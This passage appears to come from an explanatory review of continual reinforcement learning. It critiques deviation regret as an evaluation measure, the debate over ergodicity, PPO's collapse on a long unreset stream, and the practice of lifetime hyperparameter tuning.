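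$$\rho_T(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[G_t^H \mid \phi(\sigma), h_{t-1}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[G_t^H \mid \sigma, h_{t-1}\big]\Big).$$

If this regret is positive, the agent would have done better, on average over the situations it actually reached, by switching to the deviation for the next $H$ steps. The agent should reduce the regret to zero for every deviation in a chosen set.

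Elelimy and colleagues defend the idea with an example in which an agent's first action decides which game it will play from then on. If it goes left, it plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always chooses rock. If it goes right, it plays Go against a strong opponent. The agent doesn't know this in advance. By expected return, a simple agent that happens to go left would rank above an excellent learner that goes right and eventually wins most of its games of Go. Deviation regret measures only how well each agent adapted to the game it got. Elelimy and colleagues accept that it therefore can't be used to rank two agents that end up in different situations.

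The agent can estimate its deviation regret from its own experience. It weights each recorded stretch of $H$ steps by the probability of the recorded actions under the deviation, divided by their probability under the agent's own policies. Elelimy and colleagues prove that this estimate converges in any environment if the agent always takes every action with at least some fixed positive probability. But it may need an enormous amount of experience. If an agent chooses between two actions by a fair coin toss, only about one 20-step stretch in a million matches a given deterministic policy. That stretch gets a weight of about a million, and all the others get zero. Continuing to try every action is also dangerous in a world with traps.

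The result depends heavily on the discount rate. Suppose the agent that follows the best policy for the machine is assessed with $\gamma = 0.5$ and a long $H$. It finds the machine Good on five mornings in six and Worn on the rest. Its discounted return, averaged over all mornings, is 15, but would be 16.3 if it never serviced the machine again. It therefore has positive regret for not adopting a policy that would lower its earnings from 7.5 a day to 4. An agent that never services its machine ends up with only Worn mornings, and from there no other policy does better at this discount rate, so it has no regret in the long run. The problem disappears at $\gamma = 0.9$.

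Elelimy and colleagues acknowledge that the discount rate matters, and they give a two-state example. Staying in the better state gives a reward of 2 per step, staying in the worse one gives 1, and switching gives −10. With $\gamma = 0.5$, an agent in the worse state should stay there, because staying has a discounted return of 2 and switching back has one of −8. They think it would make little sense to count its arrival there against it forever. With $\gamma$ above 11/12, switching back is worthwhile, and an agent that stays has regret.

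This leniency is reasonable after an uninformed choice, but it also excuses avoidable disasters, as do other measures that count errors only along the agent's own path. If an agent breaks its only machine on day 30, only the first 30 terms of the sum can add to its regret, each by at most $10H$, because the machine earned 10 a day. The regret is therefore at most $300H/T$, which shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. Elelimy and colleagues suggest increasing $H$ slowly over time, so that an agent stuck where it can't learn will eventually have a reason to leave. This works if there is a way out, but an agent with a broken machine has none, and its regret still shrinks to zero as long as $H$ grows more slowly than $T$.

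### Continual learning in an ergodic world

Elelimy and colleagues think ergodicity is unrealistic, because nobody can return to a past state of the world. They also observe that continual learning is unnecessary in familiar problems where ergodicity holds, such as grid worlds and Go. Rojas and Lee prove in reply that a problem can require continual learning whether or not its environment is ergodic.

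They use a definition by Abel and colleagues from 2023. It starts from a set of basic policies among which the agent switches, and a problem counts as continual if no best agent ever settles on one of them. The proof then needs only two examples:

- An environment has one state and two actions. The first action is better for a while, then the second, then the first again, and so on for ever. The single state always recurs, but the best agent has to keep switching.
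- An environment has two states with no way between them, and chance decides where the agent starts. In both states the better action keeps changing. The agent has to keep switching here too, although half of the environment is out of its reach.

Rewards change over time in both examples, so the first environment may have more than one state. If the state includes the position in the cycle, the environment still returns to every state and the conclusion still holds, although the process becomes periodic. But an agent that could see this position would need only one fixed policy. Whether the agent "never stops learning" therefore depends on which policies we allow it to settle on, as with the monthly batches of machines. Rojas and Lee also mention an agent with too little capacity for a large, stationary environment. This case fits the big world hypothesis better than either of their examples.

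The theorem shows that ergodicity and continual learning are compatible, but not that ergodicity is realistic. In their method, Rojas and Lee treat a changing world as a sequence of decision processes and assume only that each one is unichain or communicating by itself. The agent doesn't need to be able to return to an earlier process. In practice, each process must also last long enough for the agent to learn something.

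### Experiments on one long stream

Elelimy and colleagues tested how a current algorithm, PPO, performs without resets. They turned a simulated robot's swimming task into a continuing one and trained PPO on it for 50 million steps with each of ten random seeds. Every agent improved for a while and then failed, and by 20 million steps none was still learning.

They then looked for a policy that would have done better, using saved copies of each agent's own neural network from different points in the same run as deviations. After an agent had failed, the best of its saved copies almost always earned more than the agent did. So the network could represent a good policy, and the agent had found one and lost it. Average reward alone would have shown the failure, but not that a better policy was available to the agent.

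This is good evidence that PPO can break down on a long stream, but weaker evidence for abandoning fixed policies, because the policy that beat the failed agents was itself fixed. The physics of the simulated robot doesn't change, so an agent that had stopped learning at the right moment would have done better. The PPO settings were also based on ones commonly used for this family of robots, whose tasks usually run in episodes.

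Rojas and Lee tested a method that does adapt, but on a far simpler problem. At every step, their agent chose between a red and a blue world, each with its own distribution of rewards, and it tried to maximise the average of its worst rewards. Rojas and Lee changed either the distributions or the share of rewards that counted as "worst". In both cases the agent switched to the better world during the same run. However, there were only two worlds and the agent could move freely between them, so it could never get stuck in one or lose the chance to try the other.

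Both experiments ran in simulators, where researchers can start any number of new lives. Experiments that carry a language model's memory across episodes, such as those in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, also still involve some repetition, because the environment restarts for every attempt.

Designers can also rely on repetition before the reported run begins. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, criticise what they call lifetime tuning, in which designers test an agent's settings in the environment where it will be judged, for as long as it will run there. For Atari games, they may try each setting for 200 million frames, then report results for the best one over 200 million frames. An agent tuned in this way may learn from a single unbroken stream, but its designers have already run other versions of it in the same environment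 many times. A robot that has to learn in somebody's home would not have had those earlier runs.
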